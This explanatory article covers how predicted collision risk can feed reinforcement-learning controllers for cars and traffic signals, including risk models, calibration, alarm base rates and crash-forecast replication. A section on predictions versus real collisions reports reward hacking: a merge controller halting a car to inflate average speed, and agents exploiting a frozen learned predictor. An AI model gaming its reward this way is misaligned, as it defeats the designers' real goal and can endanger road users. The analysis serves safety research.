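# Predicted collision risk as a signal for reinforcement-learning control of urban vehicles and traffic

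## What does it mean to steer vehicles or traffic by predicted collision risk?

Steering by predicted collision risk means that an estimated crash probability influences what a vehicle or traffic signal does next. This takes two programs. The first is a risk model, which learns from examples to estimate collision risk. Collision risk is the probability that a collision happens within a stated time and place, given the available information and, where stated, a particular action. The second program is a controller that learns by reinforcement. It tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring high numbers. A risk model can also be used without such a controller, for example to warn a human driver, and a controller can learn without crash forecasts.

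Much of the work on using predicted collision risk to control vehicles or traffic concerns intersections. The US Federal Highway Administration's *About Intersection Safety* reports that roughly a quarter of US traffic deaths and half of traffic injuries occur there, including 12,036 of the 42,514 deaths in 2022.

### The loop

The risk model and the controller work in a loop. The risk model predicts the risk from the observed traffic, the controller acts, the traffic changes, and the controller learns from the result. Dong and Guo (2025) built a complete loop in a traffic simulator in *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections*. The controller takes over a simulated car 30 metres before a junction without signals. At each step it receives the car's speed and distance to the stop line, the queues and waiting times on the approaches, and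 a map of which parts of the junction are occupied. It then chooses an acceleration between −3 and +3 metres per second squared. The risk model takes the ten most recent pairs of situation and action and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is part of the controller's feedback. The other cars respond before the next step.

When a car's run ends, the software labels the run 1 for a collision or 0 for a safe arrival and stores it. The risk model trains on these stored runs, so its examples come from traffic that the controller helped produce.

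The order of the steps can differ. In *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the trained car first checks the predicted risk of a candidate action, then changes its decision if the risk exceeds a threshold.

### A car waiting to turn left

In a country that drives on the right, a car stopped at a junction makes an unprotected left turn when it crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow to hold that traffic back. It must decide whether to go now or wait. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) gives this manoeuvre the highest safety load of the 21 driving behaviours it classifies, because the car has to judge the gap in the oncoming traffic, watch for pedestrians on two crossings, follow the signal, and settle priority with drivers turning left from the other side. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale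 Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that one driving program, Autoware.Universe, collided in 7 of 273 staged test runs of the manoeuvre. Time-to-collision is the time until two road users would meet if both kept their speed and course. In all seven collisions, it was about 1.1 seconds or less when the encounter began.

The left turn also illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the information that describes the situation, here the positions and speeds of the oncoming cars and how long the turning car has waited. The action is the choice, here "go" or "wait". The policy is the learned rule that maps what the controller observes to an action. The reward is the number the controller receives at each step.

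Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) simulated almost exactly this problem in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the car chose to wait or go, and once it chose to go, it could not reverse the decision. The reward was +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision, and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step.

The controller does not try to make the next reward as large as possible. It tries to maximise the total of all the rewards to come, usually with later ones counting for less. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, defines this total, the return, in a way that comes to

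$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \ldots$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward that follows the current action, $r_2$ is the reward one step later, and so on, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward matters. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision penalty of −10 received three seconds (fifteen steps) later counts as about −8.6 now. The value of a state is the controller's expected return if it follows its policy from that state.

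If such a controller waits five seconds for a perfectly safe gap, it loses 0.01 on each of 25 steps, so its total reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, ignoring discounting and the time the turn itself takes. Going now, with a probability $p$ of a collision, has an expected reward of $(1-p) \times 1 + p \times (-10) = 1 - 11p$. The two are equal at a $p$ of about 2.3%, and at lower risks going now has the higher expected reward. This threshold follows from the sizes of the three rewards, and nobody chose it as an acceptable chance of a crash. Doubling the collision penalty would roughly halve it.

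The controller of Isele and colleagues was never given a collision probability. It learned the relative value of "go" and "wait" from 250,000 simulated runs. A much simpler method is to go whenever the time-to-collision exceeds a fixed threshold. With the threshold set to avoid collisions, this rule caused none in their main tests, but in heavy traffic on a six-lane road it got the car across within the 20-second limit in only 39% of trials. The learned controller got the car across in time in 98% of trials, but collided in 0.84%.

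### One car, one set of signals, or a network

The controller may drive one vehicle, run the signals at one junction, or coordinate many vehicles or junctions. These jobs differ in what the controller can observe and what it can change.

A controller for one car typically receives the car's own motion, the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, the colour of the lights and the intended route. It can accelerate, brake, steer or change lane. Its view of the road is detailed but limited to what its sensors reach. Isele and colleagues tested this limit in simulation by placing obstacles that hid part of the road, doubling the traffic and preventing other cars from slowing down. A controller that could only wait or go collided in 28% to 37% of trials. When they added a third action, creeping forward for a better view, the collision rate fell to between 4% and 7%.

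A signal controller has less detailed information than a vehicle's controller and influences traffic only through the lights. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026), the controller of a simulated junction receives the number of vehicles in each lane and the time that the current green has lasted. It then picks which pair of compatible movements goes next, within fixed rules on minimum green and clearance times. It cannot brake a car, but it can stop oncoming traffic and show a green arrow so that a left-turning driver doesn't have to judge when to cross. The study rewarded the controller only for reducing delay, while the fixed rules protected against crossing paths by ruling out conflicting greens. A risk signal would also reward the controller for avoiding crashes that legal signal timings still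 allow.

In a road network, the signals at one junction affect the arrivals at the next. A single program controlling every junction would soon have too many choices to consider, because eight signal settings at each of 196 junctions give about $10^{177}$ combinations at every step. *CoordLight* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each junction its own learner, in simulated networks of up to 196 junctions. Each learner uses data from local cameras or detectors in the road surface, chooses among collision-free settings, and takes account of its neighbours during training. The same structure applies to a fleet of cars whose controller sets each car's acceleration. Such a controller could reduce or increase the oncoming traffic faced by the driver waiting to turn left, acting from several streets away and without any information about that driver.

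### Why a penalty at impact is not enough

The obvious approach of penalising collisions without predicting them is problematic because collisions are rare and the penalty arrives late.

The first problem with learning from crashes is that they are rare. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, estimate that a vehicle as safe as a human driver would go around 100 million miles between fatal crashes. Almost everything it experiences in between carries no information about how to avoid the next one. A learning program adjusts its policy by estimating, from a batch of experience, which small change would raise the return. Liu and Feng show that if only one moment in a million is informative, then under a simplifying assumption, including the uninformative moments makes the variance of that estimate at least a million times larger.

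The left turn shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose one kind of gap leads to a collision once in 1,000 attempts and another kind twice. A learner that counts crashes would need about 23,000 attempts at each to tell them apart reliably. Learning also gets harder as the controller improves, because it has fewer collisions to learn from. Hu and colleagues give this as a main reason why methods that set a limit on safety violations seldom eliminate them.

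The collision penalty also comes late. The impact happens seconds after the decision that caused it, and the controller may have taken a dozen further actions in between, some of them sensible. The penalty is applied to the last of these actions. Dong and Guo also note that a wrong decision may cause no collision at the time, and a reasonable decision after it may then end in a crash.

A system trained with only a crash penalty can also learn a useless strategy. *DriveMind* (2025) includes two comparison systems whose reward was −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Staying still was often the best strategy because it avoided collisions, and one of the two systems settled at speeds near zero. Adding a reward for progress, such as the +1 for crossing in the left-turn example, fixes this problem but does not make the crash penalty occur more often or earlier.

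A prediction can help with both problems. If a risk model puts the danger of going now at 4%, and of going two seconds later at 0.2%, the controller can compare how dangerous the two options are when it has to choose, without a crash having to happen first. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) offers some evidence that such a signal can provide much of what a controller needs to learn safe driving. Its controller receives a reward at every step that reflects how hazardous the scene looks, and it learned to drive safely even with the explicit collision penalty set to zero. This evidence is somewhat weakened by the fact that a collision also ended all further reward, so the controller was still penalized indirectly for crashing.

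The risk model also needs training data, so using one moves the shortage of crashes from the controller to the model. The shortage is easier to deal with there because the model can be trained on recordings, simulated crashes and near misses without driving anything. Dong and Guo, for instance, drew half of every training batch from runs that had ended in a collision.

### The prediction is not the collision

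The main concern is that a controller rewarded for low predicted risk learns to lower the prediction. This usually means safer driving, but where the prediction differs from the real danger, the controller still minimizes the prediction.

Researchers sometimes deliberately label events other than crashes as collisions. During training, Dong and Guo counted a car as having collided if it slowed almost to a halt inside the junction, because their simulator treats such emergency stops as harmless. This is reasonable, but a model trained on those labels predicts a mixture of crashes and near-stops.

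Reward hacking occurs when a learner earns a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour, many of them reward hacking. The best-known traffic example comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which simulated cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The controller was rewarded for high average speed, as a stand-in for short journeys. Controllers with small neural networks merged, slowing the other cars slightly, but those with larger networks stopped the merging car altogether. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to make room, while average journey time got much worse. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which uses the same task, describes the stopped car blocking the cars behind it indefinitely.

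Speed is not collision risk, and imperfect rewards do not always end this way. Of the nine that Pan and colleagues tried, in traffic and other settings, five led to worse results on the real goal. A closer parallel is earlier work they cite on video games, where the reward came from a learned predictor, as it does with a risk model. When the predictor was frozen and the agent kept optimising against it, the agent ended up with a high predicted score but a low actual score.

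In the mild form of this failure, the car waiting to turn left never turns, which keeps its predicted risk close to zero while the queue behind it grows. In the dangerous form, the risk model misjudges a gap. Suppose the model predicts a 0.1% risk of collision when the true risk is 3%, perhaps because its training data included few motorcycles. The controller then gets a good reward for turning and learns by trial and error to turn whenever that kind of gap appears. A penalty for actual collisions would eventually correct this, but learning from collisions is slow, which is why designers wanted a prediction in the first place.

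## How is collision risk predicted, and how accurate are the predictions?

The most common test of collision-risk models measures discrimination, which is how well a model's predictions separate dangerous cases from safe ones. The usual score, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen crash case gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen safe case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A controller that weighs risk against delay needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 2% of the cases given a 2% risk end in a collision. A model can score well on AUROC and still be badly calibrated. For example, dividing every prediction by thirty would turn a 3% risk into 0.1% but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the order of the cases stays the same.

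Existing methods predict collision risk from a tenth of a second to several months ahead. Many rank dangers fairly well, but few studies show that the predicted probabilities are accurate at real-world crash rates.

### Geometric measures

A surrogate safety measure is a measurable stand-in for crashes, and the best-known one is time-to-collision. For one car following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 15 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second has a time-to-collision of 1.5 seconds. The positions and speeds come from cameras, laser scanners or the car's own sensors. The measure needs no training or labels, but it assumes constant speed and course, which is rarely a safe assumption for more than a few seconds.

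Salah, Li and Wang (2026) reviewed 56 sources in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* and found that no single measure of collision risk suits every kind of encounter. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, works for rear-end conflicts but can be misleading or undefined when paths cross. A two-dimensional version projects each road user's outline forward and finds the earliest moment when the outlines overlap. They cite a comparison in which the two versions differed by roughly 20% even for critical values below 1.5 seconds. Assessing a left turn across traffic requires the two-dimensional version, which also needs accurate headings and vehicle dimensions.

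Another common measure, post-encroachment time, is the interval between one road user leaving the area where two paths cross and the other entering it. It measures how close a crossing was, but only once the crossing is over, so it can't help a driver decide whether to turn in front of a particular car. A signal controller could still use it, for example by counting close crossings in one signal cycle and adjusting the next one.

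These measures discriminate only moderately well. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) compares several of them on DeepAccident, a collection of simulated crashes. The AUROC was 0.685 for two-dimensional time-to-collision, 0.667 for post-encroachment time and 0.529 for a set of formal safe-distance rules. The study's own learned score had an AUROC of 0.793, but two earlier learned scores had 0.662 and 0.567, so learning from data did not always improve on simple geometric measures.

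Time-to-collision also cannot be computed when the gap between two cars is not closing, so it misses some dangerous situations. A driver two metres behind another car at the same speed, for example, is in obvious danger if the car in front brakes. According to *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), the follower is no faster than the leader in most car-following.

### Do near misses predict crashes?

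A near miss is usually an encounter in which a surrogate measure crosses a threshold. Near misses are attractive as training data because they are much more common than crashes, but their value depends on whether they predict crashes, which is difficult to test. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* notes that the trajectory data used to develop its measure contain no crashes, so those data can't show whether the measure predicts them.

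*Proactive Road Safety Intervention in Australia* (2026) cites earlier work by the same team, which found that clusters of near misses in Sydney coincided with official crash blackspots more than chance would explain. The team identified near misses from forces that connected vehicles recorded, such as those from harsh braking. This supports using near misses to find dangerous places, but it is weaker evidence about single encounters, because a busy road would have more near misses and more crashes even if the two had different causes.

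Extreme value theory can estimate the probability of a crash from near misses. Engineers use the same statistics to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. In traffic studies, the method fits a curve to the shortest time-to-collision values at a site and extends it to zero, where a collision occurs. Salah and colleagues describe studies that did this for road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles using data from automated vehicles.

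The extension to zero assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible when drivers misjudge gaps by varying amounts, but less so when a driver never looked, because near misses among attentive drivers may be little help in estimating how often drivers fail to look.

### Classifiers trained on crashes

A classifier learns to predict crashes from examples labeled 1 if they ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. Each example is typically a few seconds of video or vehicle movements, and the classifier usually predicts a few seconds ahead. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) traces early research of this kind to dashcam collections such as DAD and DADA-2000. A later collection from the dashcam company Nexar also covers near-collisions and marks when a warning should come.

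The meaning of a model's risk score depends on the labels used to train it. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) adds a graded label that stays at zero during safe driving and rises as a crash approaches. This trains the model to estimate how soon a crash will follow, given that one does. The score is not the probability of a crash, because a moment one second before a crash gets a high label even if most similar moments end harmlessly.

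A label of 0 is also ambiguous, because "no crash" covers both an empty road and a near miss. Sapundzhi (2026) tested a prototype driver-assistance system on 2,844 sequences from Nexar footage. The system detected 91% of the positive cases, but its false-alarm rate on the automated benchmark was 76% to 83%. Sapundzhi calls this rate unreliable because most of the clips showed near misses, and the benchmark counted correct warnings about them as false alarms. In a separate set of 113 scenarios reviewed by hand, the system gave timely warnings in 47 of 50 conflicts along the direction of travel and five nuisance alerts during close overtaking.

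Overall accuracy can be just as misleading. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) tested five vision-language models on classifying encounters with emergency vehicles as normal, near miss or collision. Because most of the encounters were normal, the model with the highest accuracy reached 70% without correctly identifying a single near miss or collision.

Some researchers train models on relative risk instead of numerical labels. In *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can say exactly how much riskier one spot on the road is than another, but simple rules can often determine which is riskier. Their system samples pairs of points around the car. It ranks a point where the car and another vehicle would overlap at the same moment above a point where their paths cross at different times, and ranks that above a point only the other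 vehicle will occupy. A network then learns a risk field, a map of numbers over the road that preserves this order.

In tests on 220 simulated routes, 15.9% of routes had a collision, compared with 22.7% for the strongest comparison system. Learning the order also worked better than learning the rules' numerical scores. However, a version that used only one camera frame at a time collided on 25.5% of routes, compared with 20.5% for the single-frame comparison system. The labels still come from hand-written rules, and a value of 0.6 in such a field means only "riskier than 0.5". *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) applies a similar idea to recordings of real drivers, including those from the 100-Car and SHRP2 studies, and its scores also show only relative risk.

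### Collision probability as a value function

Reinforcement learning can also estimate the probability of a collision. If the reward is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, with no discounting and a cut-off after two seconds, the value of a state is the probability of a collision within two seconds.

Steinecker, Luettel and Maehlisch (2024), in *Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning*, built a system called CollisionPro on this idea. It gives 20 probabilities at once, for a collision within 0.1 seconds, 0.2 seconds and so on up to 2 seconds. Let $p_i(s_t)$ be the probability of a collision within the next $i$ steps from state $s_t$, and let $c_{t+1}$ be 1 if a collision happens at the next step and 0 if not. In its simplest form, the method rests on the equation

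$$p_i(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,c_{t+1} + (1 - c_{t+1})\,p_{i-1}(s_{t+1})\,\right], \qquad p_0 = 0$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen next. A collision within two seconds happens either in the next 0.1 seconds or in the 1.9 seconds after that. If the next step passes safely and the model then estimates a 4% risk over the remaining 1.9 seconds, the training target for the earlier two-second estimate is 4%. The model can thus learn from its own later estimates as well as from crashes, and a crash also affects the risk estimates for the moments leading up to it. In practice, CollisionPro blends targets from up to ten steps ahead.

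Steinecker and colleagues trained their collision predictor on 2,000 drives in the CARLA driving simulator, which produced 744 collisions. The input was a simplified view from above over three consecutive steps. They made other drivers speed and run red lights, and the car itself exceeded the speed limit by 25%.

On 50 new collisions, the predictions were good shortly before impact and weaker earlier. The two-second estimate exceeded 20% in 98% of the collisions during the last 0.4 seconds, but in only 38% between 1.6 and 2 seconds before impact. Lowering the threshold to 0.6% raised the latter figure to 98%, but the study does not report how many safe moments would also exceed it. The study argues correctly that a single safe outcome after a 5% prediction is not an error, but a system that acts on a threshold still has a false-alarm rate, which its users would notice. The average prediction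 error on new drives was close to zero, which is encouraging but does not show that the 1% and 50% predictions are each correct.

The probabilities also depend on the driving policy. CollisionPro learned the risk of continuing with the policy that generated its data, so the old probability no longer applies if a warning makes the driver brake or a controller changes its policy. The published version also doesn't take a candidate action as input, so it cannot directly compare turning now with waiting. Steinecker and colleagues suggest adding that input for controllers that choose among a fixed set of actions.

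### What an alarm means when crashes are rare

Suppose that one in 100,000 short windows of driving leads to a collision. A risk model raises an alarm in 90% of those windows and in 5% of the safe ones. In 10 million windows there are 100 collisions, of which the model detects 90. It also raises about 500,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 5,600 is true. In general, the probability of a collision given an alarm is

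$$P(\text{collision} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate (the share of all windows that lead to a collision), $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.0009%, or nine in a million.

More careful systems have the same difficulty. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes an emergency brake intended as a last resort. In simulation, it missed 24.2% of the avoidable collisions and braked in 1.12% of the trials that needed no braking. At those rates, with one collision per 100,000 windows, only about one braking command in 1,500 would be justified. The true proportion may be higher because ordinary driving probably contains fewer confusing situations than the trials did, but it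 would have to be far higher before most commands were justified.

The alarm in the first example is still informative, because it raises the probability of a collision eighteenfold, from 0.001% to 0.018%. A controller that receives this probability can respond in proportion, perhaps by slowing slightly, instead of braking for thousands of false alarms as if each meant an imminent crash.

### How balanced training distorts probabilities

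Crashes are so rare in the data that a model can achieve very high accuracy by always predicting no crash. Developers often prevent this by balancing the training data so that crashes make up half of the examples. Balancing helps the model learn what crashes look like, but it also changes the predicted probabilities.

If 0.1% of cases are crashes, balancing the training data keeps every crash and only one in 999 safe cases. A group of 1,000 situations that look identical and have a true risk of 0.1% would contain one crash and 999 safe cases. After balancing, the group contains one crash and, on average, one safe case, so the model learns to predict a risk of 50%.

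The distortion follows a simple rule. Let $\pi$ be the real share of crashes, $\pi'$ their share in the training data, $p$ the true risk in some situation and $q$ the risk that the model reports. Balancing multiplies the odds of a crash by a constant $w$:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = w\,\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad w = \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Solving for the true risk gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q}{q + w(1-q)}$$

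In the example, $w$ is 999, so a true risk of 0.01% becomes 9%, and a true risk of 1% becomes 91%. Giving crashes extra weight in the training loss, instead of showing them more often, has the same effect.

The order of the predictions stays the same, so the AUROC does not change, but a controller's decisions change greatly. For the left-turning car described earlier, going and waiting five seconds were equally good at a collision risk of about 2.3%. If the car used this model's uncorrected output, it would wait unless the true risk were below about 1 in 43,000.

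Developers can correct the output afterwards with the formula or build the correction into training. CollisionPro built it into training. It sampled collision-related moments ten times as often as other moments, but gave each collision-related moment a tenth of the weight.

The formula is exact only if the selection of examples depends solely on whether a crash happened. Many recent models also use focal loss, which puts extra weight on examples that the model currently gets wrong. *CorrRisk-WM* (2026) combines focal loss with class balancing, and *RiskWorld* (2026) combines it with event-balanced sampling in its final calibration stage. Both also use a Brier loss, which penalises the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. On a balanced sample, this encourages predictions that match crash frequencies in that sample rather than in the original data.

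The remedy is to check the predicted probabilities against a large dataset in which crashes are as rare as in real traffic. Even if the model were perfect, 10,000 cases with a predicted risk of 0.1% would produce ten crashes only on average, and chance alone would often produce seven or thirteen.

### Crash forecasts for roads and junctions

A city can also forecast which roads will have crashes. The inputs are past crashes, traffic volume, road layout and weather. The labels come from official crash records, which omit near misses and unreported crashes. Forecasts usually cover days to months, but *Relationship analysis between traffic status, risky driving behaviors, and crash probability* (Su, 2026) used navigation data from the 30 minutes before crashes and linked changes in traffic further down the road to a higher crash probability. A monthly forecast could help a city decide where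 to change its signals or a fleet decide which streets to avoid. It is of little use for choosing between "go" and "wait" because it is the same for both actions.

Many recent forecasts use graph neural networks, which pass information between connected road segments. In *Replication Failure and Trivial Baselines in Road-Level Crash Prediction*, Patel (2026) tested how robust their results are by rebuilding the data pipeline of a graph network published in 2024 and evaluating the network in the London boroughs of Westminster, Tower Hamlets and Lambeth. The task was to predict daily crashes on each road segment over two weeks, and 99.97% of the daily counts were zero. The score was the share of crashes that fell on the 20% of segments with the highest predicted risk. Random guessing would score about 20%.

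Patel identified eleven design decisions that appeared to matter in one borough, then tested whether each effect held in another borough. The table lists the effects in percentage points.

| Design decision | First borough | Further test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of message passing between segments instead of one | −26.46 | −43.21 | Held |
| Order of spatial and temporal processing | −13.61 | −9.42 | Held |
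| Longer crash history | +15.85 | +9.70 | Held |
| Patel's network instead of the 2024 design | +18.53 | +13.51 | Held |
| Different size of hidden layers | +1.46 | −9.97 | Failed |
| Combining several networks | +1.79 | Not significant | Failed |
| Penalty on large network weights | +2.53 | −0.60 | Failed |
| Adding the class of road | −6.87 | +2.25 | Reversed |
| Using 13 inputs instead of 35 | −0.99 | −4.08, then +0.77 | Reversed |
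| Interaction between network design and crash history | +25.04 | Opposite sign | Reversed |
| Replacing input values with their ranks | +5.80 | −39.70 | Reversed |

Four effects held up and seven failed. Patel counts four of the failures as reversals, although the figures for hidden layers and for the penalty on large weights also change sign. None of the small effects held up, and some large ones also failed. Replacing inputs with their ranks produced the best result in the first borough and the worst in the second.

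Chance in training also made a large difference. A neural network starts from random numbers set by a "seed". The 2024 design's score varied across seeds by 18.2, 20.8 and 35.7 points in the three boroughs, compared with about 4 points for Patel's own network. One run in Westminster scored only 43%. A study that trained such a network once could have reported almost any score within these ranges. Even repeating one run with the same seed gave scores of 76%, 83% and 85%, because the graphics processor did not add numbers in a fixed order.

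Patel also ranked the road segments by their number of past crashes, a method that involves no learning. With about eight years of records, this ranking scored 83.9%. The 2024 design averaged 66.6% and scored lower than the ranking in all 18 test periods. Patel's own network scored 80.1%. When limited to five years of records, to match the history available to that network, the ranking scored 81.0%, and chance could easily explain its small lead over the network.

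The original study reported that its network scored 72.6%, against 45.0% for a historical average. But its data covered a single year, so the average could use at most one year of history. In London, the score of the simple ranking ranged from 22.7% to 83.9% depending only on how far back its data went.

Patel's result covers only three boroughs of one city, and the crash data were sparser than those described in the original study, for reasons Patel could not establish. A larger test in Delaware, with 458,282 crashes, found a smaller effect. Extending the records there from one month to ten years raised the score from 87.8% to 93.0% for the riskiest 20% of segments, and from 16.2% to 30.1% for the riskiest 1%. Graph networks may still be useful for forecasting crashes, but there is no evidence that a network adds anything until it predicts them better than several years of crash counts do.

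*MDAS-GNN* (Gao, 2025, not the lead author of the 2024 design) reports errors of about 3% to 4% up to twelve weeks ahead in parts of London, Manchester and Birmingham. This result looks less secure because the six comparison methods do not include a ranking by past crashes. The model also appears to forecast a risk score with hand-chosen weights for severity, road type and speed limit, so the reported errors do not measure error in crash probability.

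In *Learning Multimodal Embeddings for Traffic Accident Prediction and Causal Estimation*, Zhang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (2026) combined a graph network with satellite images in six US states and reached an average AUROC of 0.901 for predicting monthly crashes. Between 10% and 32% of the cases in their evaluation data were positive, whereas the crash totals for the six states imply that at most about 0.4% to 2.5% of road segments have a crash in an average month. This difference does not invalidate the AUROC, but it inflates the precision, which is the share of flagged segments that really had a crash. In Delaware, where 32% of cases were positive, the best precision was 67%. It would be about 10% if 2.5% of segments had a crash and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. The researchers present their predictions as relative hazard levels rather than forecasts of particular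 accidents.

*Beta Distribution Learning for Reliable Roadway Crash Risk Assessment* (Elallaf, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on calibration. Its model estimates the risk of fatal crashes from satellite images of Texas. It outputs a Beta distribution, a curve over all risks from 0 to 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is the estimated risk, and a wide curve indicates uncertainty. The model could help in places with no crash record, such as a new junction.

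The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 8.8 percentage points, compared with 10.1 to 12.8 for three other image models. A version that used images at only one scale had a gap of 17.3 points, the worst of all, so the Beta distribution alone does not explain the improvement. The full model found 53% of the crash locations, compared with 45% for the best competing model. The reported gain of 17% to 23% in detection is relative. Elallaf and colleagues did not compare the model with a ranking by past crashes. They cite an average annual accident rate of 0.1% for a small piece of US road. An average error of nearly nine points may be acceptable for sorting locations into more and less dangerous, but it could be too large to distinguish a road with that average risk from one that is ten times as dangerous.

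## How can a risk prediction enter a learned controller?

A designer can connect a risk prediction to a learned controller in five ways. The prediction can serve as an extra observation, a penalty in the reward, or a quantity whose total the controller learns to keep below a limit. A planner can also subtract it from the score of each simulated future, and a separate check can use it to block individual actions. These methods differ in whether they change the controller's objective and whether the car still needs the risk model after training.

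### What the risk refers to

A risk prediction can describe a situation, an action in a situation, or a situation under a particular policy. Suppose the car waiting to turn left has a collision probability of 0.002 if it goes now and 0.0005 if it waits four seconds for the next gap. These are risks of actions. If drivers in the training recordings went in 10% of such situations and waited in the rest, a model that receives only the situation learns the average risk, 0.1 × 0.002 + 0.9 × 0.0005 = 0.00065. Its output is the same whether the car is about to go or to wait, so the controller cannot use it to choose between the two.

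That average also depends on the drivers' habits. It would be 0.002 under a policy that always goes and 0.0005 under one that always waits. In general,

$$p_\mu(s) = \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, p_\mu(s,a)$$

The policy $\mu$ chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $\mu(a \mid s)$, and $p_\mu(s,a)$ is the risk of taking $a$ now and following $\mu$ afterwards. CollisionPro, from Steinecker and colleagues, estimates $p_\mu(s)$ for one fixed policy.

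A controller can still use the risk of a situation to choose an action if something forecasts the situation that each action leads to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, a 2024 paper on robot arms, compares a network that rates the risk of the forecast next state with one that rates the current state and action directly. For a given rate of intervention, the network that used the forecast allowed more time between collisions. However, the experiment assumed that the next positions of the moving obstacles were predictable, which is a strong assumption for city traffic.

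A model's risk prediction may barely depend on the car's action, even when the action is part of the input. In one dangerous situation, Dong and Guo changed the car's last action from full acceleration to full braking. The risk predicted by a standard network barely changed, from 0.042 to 0.039, while the risk predicted by a network that gave more weight to recent steps fell from 0.99 to 0.29. This single case shows that the second network's prediction depends on the action, but not that either of its two predictions is accurate.

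A model trained on driving recordings can also wrongly learn that braking raises the risk, because hard braking and danger occur together in the recordings (*SAFER*; Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *SAFER* therefore adds a training penalty whenever the model rates a copy of a manoeuvre with more braking as riskier than the original. The penalty corrects the direction of the effect in most cases, but would be wrong where braking really is dangerous, such as when a lorry is close behind.

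### An extra observation

The simplest route gives the controller one more input. If $o_t$ is what the controller normally observes and $\hat p_t$ is the predicted risk, the policy chooses its action from both:

$$a_t \sim \mu(\,\cdot \mid o_t, \hat p_t)$$

The reward and the objective stay the same. A reinforcement learner learns from actual outcomes how useful the predicted risk is. It can learn to ignore a poor prediction, but it may also ignore a good one because the reward doesn't penalize high predicted risk.

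Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, added a collision score to the speed and navigation inputs of a simulated driver. The driver learned by imitation, so it received no rewards or penalties for the outcomes of its actions, which could have taught it how much to rely on the score. After the same amount of extra training, the driver had 1.73 collisions per kilometre without the score, 1.87 with a noisy version and 1.61 with a cleaner one.

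### A penalty in the reward

The second route subtracts the predicted risk from the reward at each step:

$$r'_t = r_t - \lambda\, \hat p(s_t,a_t)$$

The controller now maximises a different objective, which is its original reward minus a weight $\lambda$ times the predicted risk it accumulates. Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, used an early reward of this kind, which punished risky situations as well as collisions.

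The sign of the risk term is easy to get wrong. Dong and Guo weight efficiency by 1, predicted risk by 3 and a separate safety term by 10. Their published formula adds the risk term, but their model learns to output 1 for a collision, so the formula as written would reward higher predicted risk.

The left turn shows how the weight affects the decision. Let a second of delay cost 1 and a collision cost $K$. Going now has an expected cost of $0.002K$, and waiting has an expected cost of $4 + 0.0005K$. The two are equal when

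$$0.0015K = 4, \qquad K \approx 2{,}670$$

The best policy is to go below this value and wait above it. The rewards in the simulated left turn described at the beginning make a collision about as bad as 220 seconds of delay, so the best policy there would be to go.

If the reward penalizes the same risk at ten successive steps, the difference between the options becomes 0.015 instead of 0.0015, and the break-even weight falls to about 267. A designer might set $\lambda$ to 1,000, intending a collision to be as bad as 1,000 seconds of delay. The car should then go, but it waits because the repeated penalties make a collision count as much as 10,000 seconds of delay.

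Such repetition is common because a model that predicts collisions within the next $N$ steps counts the same collision in up to $N$ successive predictions. If the predictions are calibrated for the current policy, their expected sum over a run is about $N$ times the probability that the run ends in a collision, ignoring discounting. For CollisionPro's two-second prediction, which covers 20 steps, the factor is about 20. A designer can correct for this by dividing the penalty's weight by $N$. Penalizing only the risk of a collision at the next step also works, but then most of the penalty comes just before impact, and the controller loses the early warning.

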